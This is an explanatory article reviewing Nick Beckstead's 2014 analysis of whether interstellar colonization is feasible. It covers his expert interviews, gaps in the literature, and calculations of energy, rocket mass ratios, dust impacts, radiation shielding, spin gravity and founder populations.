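# Nick Beckstead's 2014 review of whether humanity can colonize other stars

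## The question, the interviews and Beckstead's conclusion

Interstellar colonization means founding self-sufficient settlements around other stars. Proxima Centauri, the nearest star beyond the Sun, is 4.2 light years away. Voyager 1, the fastest spacecraft leaving the solar system, would take more than 70,000 years to travel that far. Physicists, engineers and science fiction writers have argued for decades over whether anyone will ever make the trip.

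In June 2014 the philosopher Nick Beckstead published a short review of the question *Will we eventually be able to colonize other stars?* It appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum, a site for discussions about where money and effort do the most good. The post was a crosspost from the Global Priorities Project, a small Oxford group that compared the world's problems to set priorities among them. Beckstead concluded that people will probably be able to colonize other stars one day, and that advances in AI and robotics would remove many of the difficulties. A reader who returned to the post later thought it might still be the best analysis of an important question for longtermism, the view that improving the very long-run future is a key moral priority.

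### Why he asked, and what exactly he asked

Beckstead was then a research fellow at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute and a trustee of the Centre for Effective Altruism. He wrote the review before becoming a grantmaker at Open Philanthropy, the job he later became known for. Open Philanthropy reported in the second half of 2014 that he was still at the Oxford institute, doing contract work for Open Philanthropy and due to join it full time in December. In late August 2014, GiveWell had announced that its project GiveWell Labs was now called the Open Philanthropy Project.

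Beckstead's interest in starflight came from moral philosophy. His 2013 doctoral thesis argued for the overwhelming importance of shaping the far future, and said that most of humanity's expected lifespan comes from the chance that our descendants will settle planets outside the solar system. Nick Bostrom, another Oxford philosopher, had used the same possibility to argue for reducing existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or of permanently losing most of humanity's potential. Some of Beckstead's correspondents resisted these arguments because they denied there was any reasonable chance of colonizing space.

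Beckstead did not think the arguments essentially depended on colonization, but he thought the evidence for it was strong enough to support them, and he wanted to test that belief. In a lecture on the same theme, according to GCRI's *Nick Beckstead Gives Lecture on Shaping the Far Future*, he cited an estimate that humanity could colonize about 4 billion galaxies, though whether it could colonize anything at all remained an open question.

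Beckstead investigated a generous version of the question, allowing unlimited time and assuming "business as usual", by which he meant no major catastrophe and no unexpected reversal of global trends. He acknowledged that people who expect ecological limits to end economic growth and invention within a century or two will reject that assumption, but he set the dispute aside. His answer therefore concerns what a civilization that keeps growing and inventing could do, and he did not estimate how likely ours is to keep going. He asked whether colonization is feasible in principle, meaning only that known physics allows it, and also whether people would develop the technology and want to use it.

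He broke a colonizing mission into six steps, all of which have to succeed:

1. Somebody makes the attempt.
2. They get everything they need to build a civilization into a spaceship.
3. They get the ship moving fast in the right direction.
4. Enough of the cargo, living or not, survives the voyage.
5. The ship slows down near its target.
6. The cargo becomes a civilization on arrival.

The steps need not succeed on the first try. With unlimited time, losing a ship halfway to Proxima Centauri would be a setback, but it would not show that colonization is impossible.

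He listed the obstacles he knew of to these steps: energy, the effects of weightlessness and cosmic radiation on the body, lifespans much shorter than the voyage, inbreeding in a small crew, finding a hospitable destination, the scale of an industrial society, cost, and political opposition. For each he found either a proposed solution or an argument that people could overcome it. He was least sure of the last step, building a civilization at the destination. There he relied on what he called an intuition, that machines able to do essentially everything humans do could build a civilization even in a place that would kill a human settler. He had seen little detailed work on how they would do this, and he had not looked closely at a 1981 design for a self-replicating factory on the Moon that Anders Sandberg, a colleague at the institute, had pointed him to. He also conceded that readers with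 different background assumptions would be especially likely to disagree with him on this point.

The five questions he left for further work show how much was still open:

- Does the list contain all the significant known obstacles?
- How likely is an unknown one that would make colonization impossible?
- Given sufficiently advanced AI, robotics and molecular manufacturing (building things with atomic precision), is colonization definitely feasible?
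- Will those advances come under business as usual?
- Do we know that some physically possible engine could reach several percent of *c*, the speed of light, about 300,000 km per second?

These are large gaps. If the advanced machines never arrive, for instance, the step he trusted least loses its main support.

### Four interviews

Beckstead spent 36 hours on the project. He searched Google, Google Scholar and Amazon for phrases such as "space colonization" together with "feasible" or "impossible", followed up references, and relied heavily on Wikipedia. He said this was because he was new to the field, it had few authoritative sources, and he wanted an answer quickly. He also interviewed four people and chose some of his questions well. In one, he asked the interviewee to imagine having learned that colonization was impossible even in principle, and then to name the most plausible reasons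 why, which is a good way to get objections from an optimist.

Sandberg, whose doctorate is in computational neuroscience, had co-written "Eternity in Six Hours" (2013), a paper on sending probes to other galaxies that would build copies of themselves and other equipment from local material. He told Beckstead that it would probably take new physics to show that colonization is infeasible in principle. He thought advanced AI and molecular manufacturing were both possible and would make colonization especially likely to be possible, but that it could be done without them. He was more guarded in March 2014, in *Anders Sandberg on Space Colonization* (Muehlhauser, 2014). He said that colonizing most of the Milky Way would be straightforward given the 2013 paper's technological assumptions, but that demonstrating this would need much more design work. He suggested that critics look for fundamental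 limits on engine efficiency and on how small a payload can be, and he listed the poorly known distribution of larger dust grains among the things most in need of study.

Robert Zubrin, the founder of the Mars Society, which campaigns for settling Mars, was the most confident of the four. According to Beckstead's notes, he saw no insurmountable obstacle and could think of nothing remotely plausible and consistent with known physics that would change his mind. He said the skeptics he knew of were environmentalists who did not engage with technical arguments. He also stressed that there are no "experts" on space colonization, only people with more or less expertise. If he is right, that is a problem for a review that rests partly on expert opinion, and it should count against his own certainty as much as anyone else's.

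Geoffrey Landis, a NASA scientist who also writes science fiction, gave the most useful interview. In *A conversation with Geoffrey Landis on space colonization on 10 April 2014*, Beckstead (2014) records him as saying that starflight will be extremely difficult but is definitely possible in principle. Landis listed seven ways it might fail. One is that machines would have to work for hundreds or even tens of thousands of years, and few last that long now. Repair systems might solve the problem, but nobody has yet built one that does, and he thought it unclear whether anyone could.

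Landis also identified a disagreement that underlies the whole subject. When physics permits something we cannot yet do, people disagree about whether the burden of proof lies with those who expect us to learn how or with those who think we never will. Zubrin puts it on the doubters. Landis took a middle position in many of these cases: the thing might be feasible, but nobody has yet proved that it is. He also left room for unknown obstacles and mentioned the Fermi paradox, the puzzle that we see no alien civilizations although there seem to be many places and much time for one to arise and spread. If every obstacle on the list can be overcome, their absence becomes harder to explain.

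Charles Stross, a science fiction author, was the pessimist among the interviewees, and Beckstead had sought him out for that reason. Stross's 2007 essay "The High Frontier, Redux" had the best skeptical arguments Beckstead had seen. According to Beckstead's notes, Stross thought colonization would be extremely challenging for biological humans. He argued that an industrial civilization probably needs at least a billion people, and he found it very hard to see how a colony could replace ours with fewer than hundreds of thousands, which would mean accelerating a vessel the size of a nation. He saw no insurmountable obstacle for advanced AI or uploaded minds (human minds running as software), but he thought it was unsettled whether either could exist. He said digital uploading may be impossible if the mind turns out to be inherently analog or quantum.

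Stross had already denied that interstellar travel is impossible in the 2007 essay, in a passage that George Dvorsky quoted in *Stross* (2007). He said it would take outrageous amounts of cheap energy or highly efficient robot probes, among other options. In a comment on the technology site Slashdot (2007), he called it "really really difficult" without breakthroughs that might never come, saw no economic return in it, and described the motives for it as quasi-religious. Paul Gilster, who wrote one of the pro-starflight books on Beckstead's list, granted in Centauri Dreams' *Interstellar Conundrum* (2007) that much of what Stross said was true.

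Beckstead counted one pessimist out of four. The count is less informative than it sounds, because the four were not all affirming the same claim. Zubrin believes that biological humans will live around other stars, and Stross doubts it. None of them disputed the narrower claim that sufficiently capable machines, if they exist, can colonize other stars. This is the claim the interviews support best and the one Beckstead's conclusion most depends on.

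### Who writes about starflight

Besides the interviews, Beckstead relied on the fact that he found no book or academic paper arguing that colonization was impossible. Everything he found on the subject was by someone who thought it possible, and he believed he would have found the important opposing works if they existed.

Beckstead had missed at least one published argument against the feasibility of starflight, by a Nobel laureate. Purcell (1960), in *Radioastronomy and Communication Through Space*, considered a round trip to a place 12 light years away at a top speed of 99% of *c*. Even with a perfect engine burning matter and antimatter, a 10-ton payload would need a 400,000-ton rocket. Purcell called this "preposterous" and said that people who talked seriously about *Lebensraum* (living space) among the stars were talking nonsense. Freitas (1979), in *Xenology*, named seven authors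 who had argued that starflight was impossible or grossly unfeasible, including Purcell, the radio astronomer Sebastian von Hoerner and Isaac Asimov. Robert Freitas also co-wrote the lunar factory design that Sandberg had passed on to Beckstead.

The omission disproves the claim about the search but does much less damage to the conclusion. Purcell ruled out a fast round trip in a rocket that carries all its fuel from the start, which is not the kind of mission Beckstead had in mind. Purcell chose a speed that would keep the trip from taking many generations, and he assumed that the travelers would come home. Phoenix (2015), in an essay on the lecture, accepted the arithmetic but rejected those choices. Colonists would not come back. They could send machines, or travel at 10% or even 1% of *c* in a generation ship, a slow vessel on which people live, have children and die before their descendants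 arrive.

The same episode bears on Beckstead's worry that only people who find space colonization plausible may be excited enough to write about it. If so, the agreement among published works would be weak evidence that colonization is possible. Purcell and von Hoerner are counterexamples, since they were skeptics who wrote about it. Phoenix suspects the opposite bias among scientists who hope to hear from alien civilizations by radio, because contact is safe if nobody can travel between stars. Purcell did call such a conversation "utterly benign". But Phoenix has little evidence for this suspicion about motive, and such a motive would not make the skeptics' calculations wrong.

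Beckstead knew nothing of this older literature and gave three replies of his own. In one, he cited Landis's report that informed people in nearby fields, such as researchers at NASA, mostly had not thought deeply about interstellar colonization and had no opinion on it. Beckstead reasoned that if there were good but little-known arguments for impossibility, these people would know them. This is the weakest of his replies, because people who have not thought deeply about a question are unlikely to know the arguments on either side, and we would expect them to have no opinion whether or not colonization is possible.

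Beckstead found a fair number of magazine pieces and blog posts declaring starflight impossible, but they were surprisingly bad. Some cited the harm weightlessness does to the body without considering that spinning the ship could produce artificial gravity. If informed skeptics had a strong case, some of it should have appeared in these pieces. That inference is reasonable up to a point, though Beckstead acknowledged that the scientists quoted in them might have had better arguments than the journalists reported.

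His remaining reply was that Stephen Hawking had drawn wide press attention by saying that humanity must spread into space to survive, so anyone with a convincing rebuttal had every reason to publish it. Purcell's case partly supports this reply and partly weakens it. Purcell did make his skeptical argument public, as Beckstead would predict, but a search in 2014 missed it. Together, the replies make it unlikely that a decisive refutation has gone unnoticed, but they don't show that a small group of interested people is representative of scientific opinion.

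In a 2014 report on human spaceflight, a committee of the National Research Council, an arm of the US National Academies, wrote that it was "not possible to say" whether off-Earth settlements could ever outlive the human presence on Earth, and that only pushing the human frontier in space could answer the question. The committee favored continuing human spaceflight, so it had no obvious motive to understate the prospect. Beckstead fairly noted that only two of the report's 285 pages dealt with the matter. The committee was also considering human settlements in general, while Beckstead's hopes rested on machines. Even so, its caution is evidence against his claim that the best-informed people generally expect success. The claim might hold if "best-informed" means people who have worked on starflight in particular, but then the selection worry applies again.

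The opinions he gathered were also not independent. Sandberg recommended the other three interviewees. He worked at the same institute as Beckstead, co-wrote one of the main technical sources, helped to choose the formulas for a calculation about dust, and commented on the draft. Stross's name also came up through Wikipedia and Landis. When Beckstead asked his interviewees for critics he had missed, he was referred to Stross, who knew of no critique more developed than his own. When he asked Landis who else was well informed, Landis named groups such as the 100 Year Starship and the Tennessee Valley Interstellar Workshop, which people join because they want starflight to happen. The four men's agreement is therefore much weaker evidence than agreement among four people found separately, though this doesn't make them wrong.

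### Seven ways to fail

A commenter on the forum objected on different grounds, arguing that colonization could be more likely to fail than succeed even if each step is likely to work. The commenter counted seven things that could go wrong: the six steps, plus some unknown obstacle. If each has a 10% chance of failing, independently of the others, the chance that all seven go right is 0.9^7, or about 48%, which leaves a 52% chance that at least one fails.

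Beckstead replied that he had not done such a calculation but agreed that it mattered and that the obstacles are not independent. Speeding up and slowing down are basically one problem. Packing what you need, keeping it intact on the way and building with it on arrival are closely related, because equipment that can build a civilization in a hostile place can probably also maintain itself in transit. Whether people ever decide to go depends partly on whether the other problems, known and unknown, can be solved.

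Sorted that way, the seven items collapse into roughly three groups: propulsion, the settlement and its equipment, and a last group for the will to go and unknown obstacles. If each group has a 10% chance of failing and the groups are independent of one another, the overall chance of failure is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%. The starting figure matters as much as the grouping does:

| Chance that each one fails | Seven independent obstacles | Three independent groups |
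|---|---|---|
| 5% | 30% | 14% |
| 10% | 52% | 27% |
| 20% | 79% | 49% |

The right-hand column favors Beckstead's conclusion because it assumes that either all the obstacles in a group are overcome or none are. If they were less closely linked, the answer would fall between the two columns. The commenter chose 10% as an illustration, and nobody in the exchange offered evidence for it. Because Beckstead allowed unlimited time and repeated attempts, "failure" has to mean that no one ever overcomes an obstacle, which is much stronger than losing a mission. On that reading, one could defend a figure well below 10% for some of the engineering problems, but it is hard to see how anyone would defend any figure for unknown obstacles.

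Beckstead also argued that because people who know more than he does say all these obstacles can be overcome, he has more reason to trust them about the others if they prove right about one. This is sound, but if one obstacle turned out to be fatal, it would both end the project and give reason to doubt the same people's judgment on the rest. The link between the obstacles makes it more likely that the experts are right about everything or wrong about several things at once, but it doesn't make any particular obstacle easier to overcome. Because Sandberg is behind so much of the testimony, a shared mistake is a real possibility.

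## Calculations from known physics: energy, speed, braking and dust

Beckstead took his energy figures from Stross, the pessimist among his interviewees. Stross's *The High Frontier, Redux* describes roughly the smallest crewed mission he could defend, in which a 2,000 kg capsule carries one astronaut and a kit of self-copying machinery to Proxima Centauri at 0.1c, taking 42 years. Relativistic effects are small at that speed, so the kinetic energy is about half the mass times the square of the speed, or 9 × 10¹⁷ joules (J). Stopping takes the same amount of energy. The total, about 2 × 10¹⁸ J, equals roughly five days of the world's electricity production in 2007, or a day and a half of its total energy use in 2008.

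Stross called this a lower bound. He assumed that all the energy goes into moving the ship and that the power comes from outside, so the ship carries no fuel. His assumption about mass matters more. He allowed ten tonnes of structure per person, so even 100,000 colonists, fewer than he thought necessary, would need a million-tonne ship. Accelerating it to 0.1c and stopping it again would take 9 × 10²³ J, which is about 1,900 years of world energy use at the 2008 rate, or about 2 milliseconds of the Sun's output.

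| What travels | Speed | Energy to speed up and stop | Equivalent world energy use, 2008 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A 30-gram machine | 0.1c | 2.7 × 10¹³ J | 2 seconds |
| Stross's capsule, 2,000 kg | 0.1c | 1.8 × 10¹⁸ J | 1.4 days |
| Stross's generation ship, 200 people, 2,000 tonnes | 0.01c | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ J | 2 weeks |
| A 500-tonne machine | 0.1c | 4.5 × 10²⁰ J | 11 months |
| A million-tonne ship | 0.1c | 9 × 10²³ J | 1,900 years |

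The energy needed depends mainly on the payload, and it grows more than 30 billion times from the first row of the table to the last. Traveling ten times slower cuts the energy only by a factor of 100, and a generation ship more than cancels that saving because people need room. An engineer in one of the skeptical articles cited in Beckstead's review for the Global Priorities Project estimated that reaching Proxima would take at least 100 times the world's total energy output. Depending on the ship, that could be about right or wrong by a factor of billions. Beckstead's bet on machines therefore helps as much by reducing the energy needed as by avoiding the frailty of human passengers.

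### The heat limit

Zubrin told Beckstead that if energy use keeps growing for 200 years as it has for the last few hundred, there will be enough energy for interstellar missions. In Do the Math's *Galactic-Scale Energy* (2011), Tom Murphy, a physicist at the University of California, San Diego, projected such growth from 12 terawatts at 2.3% a year, which multiplies energy use by ten each century. Nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat, however cleanly it is produced, and Earth can lose heat only by radiating it into space. UC San Diego reported that, in Murphy's later work, growth at that rate brings Earth's surface to the boiling point of water in just over 400 years.

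One of Beckstead's two replies was that energy use could rise a hundredfold without much effect on Earth's temperature, which he judged by eye from Murphy's graph. A rough check gives a rise of about 0.7 °C, because 1,200 terawatts is around 1% of the sunlight Earth absorbs and radiated power rises with the fourth power of temperature. That rise is hard to see on a graph that runs up to boiling, but people would notice it. At a hundred times the 2008 rate, Stross's capsule would need 20 minutes of world energy use, so the reply works for the capsule. It hardly works for the million-tonne ship, which would still need 19 years of world energy use.

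His other reply is much stronger. A mission could start from interplanetary space, where its waste heat would never reach Earth. At about Earth's distance from the Sun, a perfectly efficient solar collector of about 21 million square kilometers, somewhat larger than Russia, would collect the energy the million-tonne ship needs in a year. Murphy's limit therefore applies to growth on Earth's surface. Getting around it requires heavy industry in space, which Beckstead's "business as usual" has to include.

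### What a rocket can do

Stross's ship carried no fuel. A real rocket does, and it spends most of its propellant on pushing the rest of its propellant. The relativistic rocket equation gives the price:

mass ratio = exp(artanh(v/c) / u)

The mass ratio is the rocket's mass before the burn divided by its mass after, v is the speed gained, and u is the exhaust speed as a fraction of c. At a tenth of light speed, artanh(v/c) is almost equal to v/c, so the exponent is roughly the desired speed divided by the exhaust speed. Stopping doubles the exponent, which squares the mass ratio.

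Chemical rockets cannot realistically reach a tenth of the speed of light (0.1c). *The Physics of Interstellar Travel* (Bailer-Jones, 2026) gives their best exhaust speed as about 4.5 km per second. Ed Regis, a science writer whose skeptical essay Beckstead discussed, had said that a chemical starship would need a Jupiter's mass of propellant to reach 0.1c. His estimate was far too low, because the ratio of the ship's fueled mass to its empty mass would be a number with nearly 2,900 digits.

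Nuclear reactions release about ten million times more energy per kilogram than chemical fuels. In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) calculated exhaust speed as a fraction of the speed of light using u = √(2η − η²), where η is the fraction of the fuel's mass that becomes energy. After small deductions for structure and losses, they got 0.0397 for fission and 0.0843 for fusion. These values are close to ideal because Armstrong and Sandberg assumed that essentially all the remaining energy goes into a straight jet. They also assumed that 90% of the fission fuel burns, compared with a little over 50% in the reactor designs they cited. Their fusion figure is for deuterium and tritium, which release most of their energy in a neutron that a magnetic nozzle can't steer. Deuterium and helium-3 would give about the same figure with charged products, but Earth has almost no helium-3.

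The table sets these values beside exhaust speeds that Bailer-Jones lists from particular engine designs. Each mass ratio covers both speeding up and stopping.

| Engine | Exhaust speed | Cruise at 0.1c | Cruise at 0.05c | Cruise at 0.03c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fusion, near-ideal | 0.0843c | 11 | 3.3 | 2.0 |
| Fission, near-ideal | 0.0397c | 157 | 12 | 4.5 |
| Direct fusion drive (a reactor heats the propellant) | 0.05c | 55 | 7.4 | 3.3 |
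| Daedalus (exploding fusion pellets) | 0.033c | 440 | 21 | 6.2 |
| Fission fragments used as exhaust | 0.017c | 130,000 | 360 | 34 |

Most real rockets have mass ratios below 20. None of the three engine designs can reach 0.1c and stop with a ratio that low. For 0.05c, the direct fusion drive needs a ratio below 20 and Daedalus needs one slightly above it. For 0.03c, both need ratios well below 20.

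This mostly answers Beckstead's question of whether some physically possible engine could reach several percent of c. Zubrin had told him that one could, and that the nearest stars were therefore decades away. The speed is defensible, but reaching Proxima would take 85 years at 0.05c and 141 years at 0.03c, not counting time to accelerate, so "decades" is fair only at the top of Zubrin's speed range.

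But the rocket equation leaves out thrust. Bailer-Jones estimates that a ship with the fission-fragment engine would take about a thousand years to reach Proxima, on optimistic assumptions, because the engine expels so little mass per second. He also notes that the direct fusion drive's target for power per kilogram is far below what such speeds require. In the 1960s, engineers tested nuclear rockets that heated hydrogen in a reactor, but the exhaust reached at most about 10 km per second, about a thousandth of what Daedalus needs. Fission and fusion release enough energy, but nobody has shown that an engine can direct so much of it backward, for years, at a useful thrust.

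Beckstead's favorite was Project Orion, a US study of a ship that would throw nuclear bombs behind it and catch the blasts on a thick plate with shock absorbers. The project cost $10 million over seven years and got as far as component tests and trials with conventional explosives before the nuclear test ban treaty ended it. The physicist Freeman Dyson, who worked on it, wrote in 1965 that it had produced "a rather firm technical basis" for believing such vehicles could fly. This is good evidence that serious people found no flaw in the principle, but weaker evidence about starflight, since a bomb-driven ship could fly without coming near several percent of the speed of light.

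A ship might be able to brake without a rocket. A magnetic sail is a superconducting loop whose field drags against the charged particles between the stars, and an electric sail does something similar with a grid of charged wires. Sandberg told Muehlhauser that a calculation by Zubrin and a colleague implied a magnetic sail could slow a probe from 99% of c to ordinary interplanetary speeds in about two centuries. If such a sail replaced the braking burn, the near-ideal fission rocket's ratio at 0.1c would fall from 157 to about 12.5. Bailer-Jones accepts the calculations but points out that the structures would be tens or hundreds of kilometers across and weigh tonnes even if made of materials that don't exist yet, so only a heavy ship could carry one.

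### Armstrong and Sandberg's probe

Armstrong and Sandberg left the launch engine at home in their design, so the probe carries a rocket only for braking. Its cargo is a replicator, a self-copying machine that lands on an asteroid. They judged 30 grams reasonable for a replicator with its AI and manipulator arms, because an acorn weighs about a gram and grows into a structure that makes more acorns. Their upper bound was 500 tonnes, from a detailed 1980 design by Freitas. With 30 grams of cargo, a fission-powered probe arriving at half the speed of light would weigh 35 tonnes, and a fusion-powered one arriving at 80% of light speed would weigh 15 tonnes.

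Long electromagnetic guns, assumed to be 50% efficient, launch the probes. Their power comes from a swarm of solar collectors around the Sun, built from material mined on Mercury. Work starts with one square kilometer of solar panels on the planet's surface. A tenth of the energy lifts rock into space, and processing the rock into collectors and placing them takes five years. Half of Mercury's material is usable. Because the new collectors send power back to speed up the digging, the planet is dismantled in 31 years, with most of the mass removed in the last four. The swarm then needs at most six hours of sunlight to launch probes at every galaxy they can reach. The six-hour case involves about 1.5 billion fusion-powered probes.

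Armstrong and Sandberg assume that people can eventually do under their own control anything that happens in nature, and that they can automate any task they can perform. The second assumption includes building a civilization, and whether machines can do that is disputed. Armstrong and Sandberg call their method exploratory engineering, and they acknowledge that checking a design against known physics is much easier than judging when, how or whether anyone could build it. If the calculations work out, no known physical law forbids the trip, but Armstrong and Sandberg give no probability that the guns and replicators will ever exist. They see strong reasons to expect that a civilization with a whole star's energy would launch such probes, because even small groups could eventually have the resources to do so, and some would want to escape a dominant power or claim galaxies before a rival did.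 This argument depends on motives, which physics calculations cannot establish.

They named rocket efficiency and dust as the weakest parts of the design. With the 500-tonne replicator and fusion rockets, the launches need 11,400 years of sunlight instead of six hours, and Sandberg told Muehlhauser that a 45% loss of efficiency would raise that to a billion years. He seems to have meant a 45% loss of exhaust speed. If the loss is in energy released, exhaust speed falls only with the square root of the energy, but the effect is still severe. Halving the energy from fission increases a probe's mass from 31 tonnes to nearly 10,000.

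Reaching a single nearby star is far easier than reaching every galaxy, and it remains feasible under much worse assumptions. Suppose the 500-tonne replicator is sent to Proxima at 0.1c. With a near-ideal fusion brake, the probe weighs about 1,650 tonnes, and launching it from a gun with 50% efficiency uses as much energy as the world would use in about three years at the 2008 rate. With Daedalus's exhaust speed, the figure is about 20 years. Neither case requires dismantling Mercury. Beckstead's conclusion therefore doesn't depend on the 30-gram machine, which is the hardest part of the paper to believe.

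### Dust and gas

Regis had also written that at starship speeds, hitting something the size of a grain of salt "would be like encountering an H-bomb." Beckstead checked the claim. A one-milligram grain, which is heavy for table salt, carries 4.5 × 10⁸ J at 0.1c, equal to about 100 kg of TNT, and the equivalent of about 1 kg at 0.01c. It would cause a one-megaton explosion only if the ship were traveling within about one part in four billion of the speed of light. A technical paper that Beckstead quoted recommended planning for grains of up to about 0.01 mg, which at 0.1c would hit with the energy of about 1 kg of TNT. He thought some bunkers and armored vehicles could already withstand explosions in this range.

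The arithmetic is right and Regis was wrong, but Beckstead considered only one impact at a time. The number of impacts grows with the area of the ship's front and the distance it travels. Bailer-Jones puts the density of gas near the Sun at about one particle per cubic centimeter, mostly hydrogen, with a hundredth as much mass in dust. At those densities, on the way to Proxima at 0.1c, each square meter of the ship's front would meet gas carrying the energy of about 7 tonnes of TNT and dust carrying the energy of about 70 kg of TNT.

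Averaged over 42 years, the gas delivers only about 20 watts per square meter, which is too little to overheat the ship, but it does erode it. Each atom penetrates to a depth on the order of millimeters and can melt the material around it, while its electrons produce damaging X-rays. Bailer-Jones cites 2017 simulations by Thiem Hoang and colleagues in which about a centimeter of graphite or quartz protects a craft from all but the largest grains, though the trip wears away much of that layer. A centimeter of graphite weighs a little over 20 kg per square meter, which a large ship can easily carry. But nobody has yet tested dust impacts at 0.05c to 0.1c, and no shield would stop a very large grain.

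The main gap is how common large grains are, which was still unknown when Sandberg spoke to Muehlhauser. Armstrong and Sandberg had dealt with dust by sending spare probes, each with a frontal area of one square centimeter and tough enough to survive a grenade. That works between galaxies, where dust is thin. Inside a galaxy the density can be a few million times higher, and Sandberg estimated a range of about a thousand parsecs (3,300 light years), or less if large grains make up more of the dust there. Beyond that, the number of spares needed rises exponentially. Proxima is only 1.3 parsecs away, so even a large error in his estimate would leave the nearest stars within reach of small probes. Zubrin's view that dust is no serious concern looks reasonable for small probes, but less so for a ship with a front the size of a football field, which would hit far more of the rare large grains.

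### Propulsion in 2026

Less than two years after Beckstead's review, the investor Yuri Milner announced Breakthrough Starshot and pledged $100 million toward it. The plan was for a 100-gigawatt laser on the ground to push gram-scale sails to 0.2c in ten minutes, so that they would pass Proxima about 20 years later. The laser has to be that powerful because its beam spreads with distance. Bailer-Jones calculates that a 10-gram sail would need only 11 gigawatt-hours of light to reach 0.085c. A one-megawatt laser, about the strongest that can run for long, would take nearly 500 days to supply it. But by the time the sail reached 0.01c, the beam from a ten-meter telescope would be 800 km wide and would mostly miss the sail.

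Most of the money for Starshot apparently never came. Philip Lubin, the physicist whose roadmap inspired the project, said his group received less than $200,000 over eight years, and the project's director said it was on hold, according to Scientific American's *How a Billionaire’s Plan to Reach Another Star Fell Apart*. James Benford, who led the sail team, disputes that the project failed. In *Starshot Is a Success (Part I)*, Benford (2026) says that it paused in 2024 after meeting its first goal, finding credible answers to the main problems, and puts its spending at about $25 million. He is defending his own work, but he acknowledges that the answers are still concepts and need experiments. According to Benford (2026), in *Starshot Is a Success (Part II)*, the laser array would combine 100 million small lasers and is about five orders of magnitude beyond the state of the art. Researchers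 have so far combined tens of lasers in the laboratory.

The same laser could push heavier craft to lower speeds. *Science from the In Situ Exploration of the Proxima Centauri System* (2026) gives 0.087c for 100 grams, 0.049c for a kilogram and 0.015c for 100 kg. These missions would still be flybys, because this kind of sail cannot stop. Armstrong and Sandberg's 30-gram replicator would fit into the 100-gram craft along with a near-ideal fusion brake, if somebody could build a fusion rocket weighing a few tens of grams.

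Slower sails don't need a laser. Gregory Matloff, who studies solar sails, told Gilster of Centauri Dreams that sunlight alone could carry large ships to the nearest star within about a thousand years. That would require an average speed of nearly 1,300 km per second, but Bailer-Jones expects future sails to reach tens or perhaps hundreds of km per second. At 300 km per second, the trip would take about 4,200 years. Beckstead sets no time limit, so a trip that long would be acceptable if the cargo lasted.

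Slow progress is a weak objection to Beckstead for the same reason. *The Search for Technosignatures* (2026) cites the astronomer René Heller's extrapolation from past speed records, which puts 0.1c at least 150 years away, a short time by Beckstead's standards. Stopping a heavy payload is the harder problem, and the fusion rocket is still the leading candidate for it. Regis has since published a book-length skeptical case. In its chapter *Three Icons of Star Travel* (2024), Regis judged that Daedalus, the British Interplanetary Society's 1970s design, "lacked a credible propulsion system." Daedalus would have had to ignite 250 fuel pellets a second for four years. The National Ignition Facility, the US laser laboratory that in 2022 first got more energy out of a pellet than its laser put in, was firing one or two a day. Laser fusion has so far yielded about a ten-thousandth of the energy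 per pellet that Daedalus needs.

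## Evidence from bodies, machines and the sky

Only trials, not calculations, can show whether people can raise healthy children on a starship, whether a machine will still run after a thousand years, or whether robots can build an industry out of bare rock. The trials so far are small. Observations of the sky provide another kind of evidence, because if somebody else had already settled the stars, we might expect to see them.

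### Weightlessness and children

Weightlessness makes astronauts lose bone and muscle, moves fluid into the upper body and can damage the eyes. The crew would also have to reproduce on a voyage of more than a few decades. In his review for the Global Priorities Project, Beckstead reported Sandberg as saying that attempts to breed mice and fish eggs in space had gone badly, and that the prevailing view was that weightlessness was the cause.

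Other results are more encouraging. Medaka, a small Japanese fish, mated aboard a space shuttle in 1994, and some of their eggs hatched in orbit. In 2023 Teruhiko Wakayama's group in Japan reported that mouse embryos thawed and grown for four days on the International Space Station had developed into blastocysts, the balls of cells that implant in the womb. But the experiment covered only a small part of a mouse pregnancy, and it did not test birth or skeletal growth in weightlessness.

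Beckstead's solution was to spin the ship, so that the floor pushes on the crew as the ground does on Earth. The acceleration is the radius times the square of the rotation rate. Full Earth gravity needs a radius of about 225 meters at two turns a minute and about 56 meters at four, though faster spinning makes people dizzier. A small craft could get a large enough radius by splitting in two and swinging the halves on a long cable. Nobody knows how much gravity a growing child needs. If a third of Earth's is enough, the ship can be much smaller.

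### Cosmic rays and submarines

Cosmic rays are atomic nuclei that arrive from every direction, many of them at close to the speed of light. They damage DNA, but the atmosphere stops most of them before they reach the ground. In 2006 Eugene Parker, the astrophysicist who predicted the solar wind, estimated that a shell of water or plastic able to protect a crew would weigh at least 400 tons. Adding that shell to Stross's 2,000 kg capsule would raise the energy needed for the trip about two-hundredfold, from 1.4 days of the world's 2008 energy use to about nine months. Larger ships need less shielding for each cubic meter of living space, because the shield grows with the area of the hull while the living space grows with its volume.

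A magnetic shield would be lighter. Parker estimated that a superconducting magnet would weigh nine tons, but he thought the field itself would pose health risks. Landis, who published a paper on magnetic shielding in 1991, believed a strong enough field would solve the problem. According to Beckstead's notes, Stross doubted it because he recalled that it would take currents of millions of amps.

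According to Beckstead's notes, Zubrin thought radiation was clearly manageable, pointing out that people had worked close to reactors on nuclear submarines for over 50 years without major problems. This is a poor comparison. A reactor is a compact source, mainly of neutrons and gamma rays with energies of a few million electronvolts, so builders can put a thick shield between it and the crew. A typical cosmic ray has hundreds of times as much energy, comes from any direction, and can break up nuclei in a thin shield, sending a spray of new particles into the cabin. The sea above a submarine also blocks cosmic rays far better than a spacecraft's hull does. Submarines show that enough shielding works, which Parker never denied; he objected to its weight.

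Machines have an easier time of it. Sandberg told Beckstead that shielded electronics and error-correcting codes could prevent fatal damage to computers.

### How many founders

A small founding group becomes inbred. Beckstead cited the anthropologist John Moore, who estimated in 2002 that 150 to 180 people could reproduce normally for 60 to 80 generations, or about 2,000 years. He also cited the "50/500" rule from conservation biology, which holds that an effective population of 50 keeps inbreeding tolerable in the short term and one of 500 preserves genetic variety in the long term. A group's effective population is the size of an idealized, randomly mating group that would lose genetic variety at the same rate as the real one, and it is usually smaller than the headcount.

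The rule follows from a formula in which a group with an effective population of N loses 1/(2N) of its remaining genetic variety each generation. At 25 years per generation, a trip to Proxima at 0.01c takes about 17 generations.

| Effective population | Lost per generation | Left after 17 generations | Left after 80 generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1% | 84% | 45% |
| 160 | 0.3% | 95% | 78% |
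| 500 | 0.1% | 98% | 92% |

The voyage itself does little harm even to a crew of 50, but the colony is harmed if it stays small for thousands of years after it arrives.

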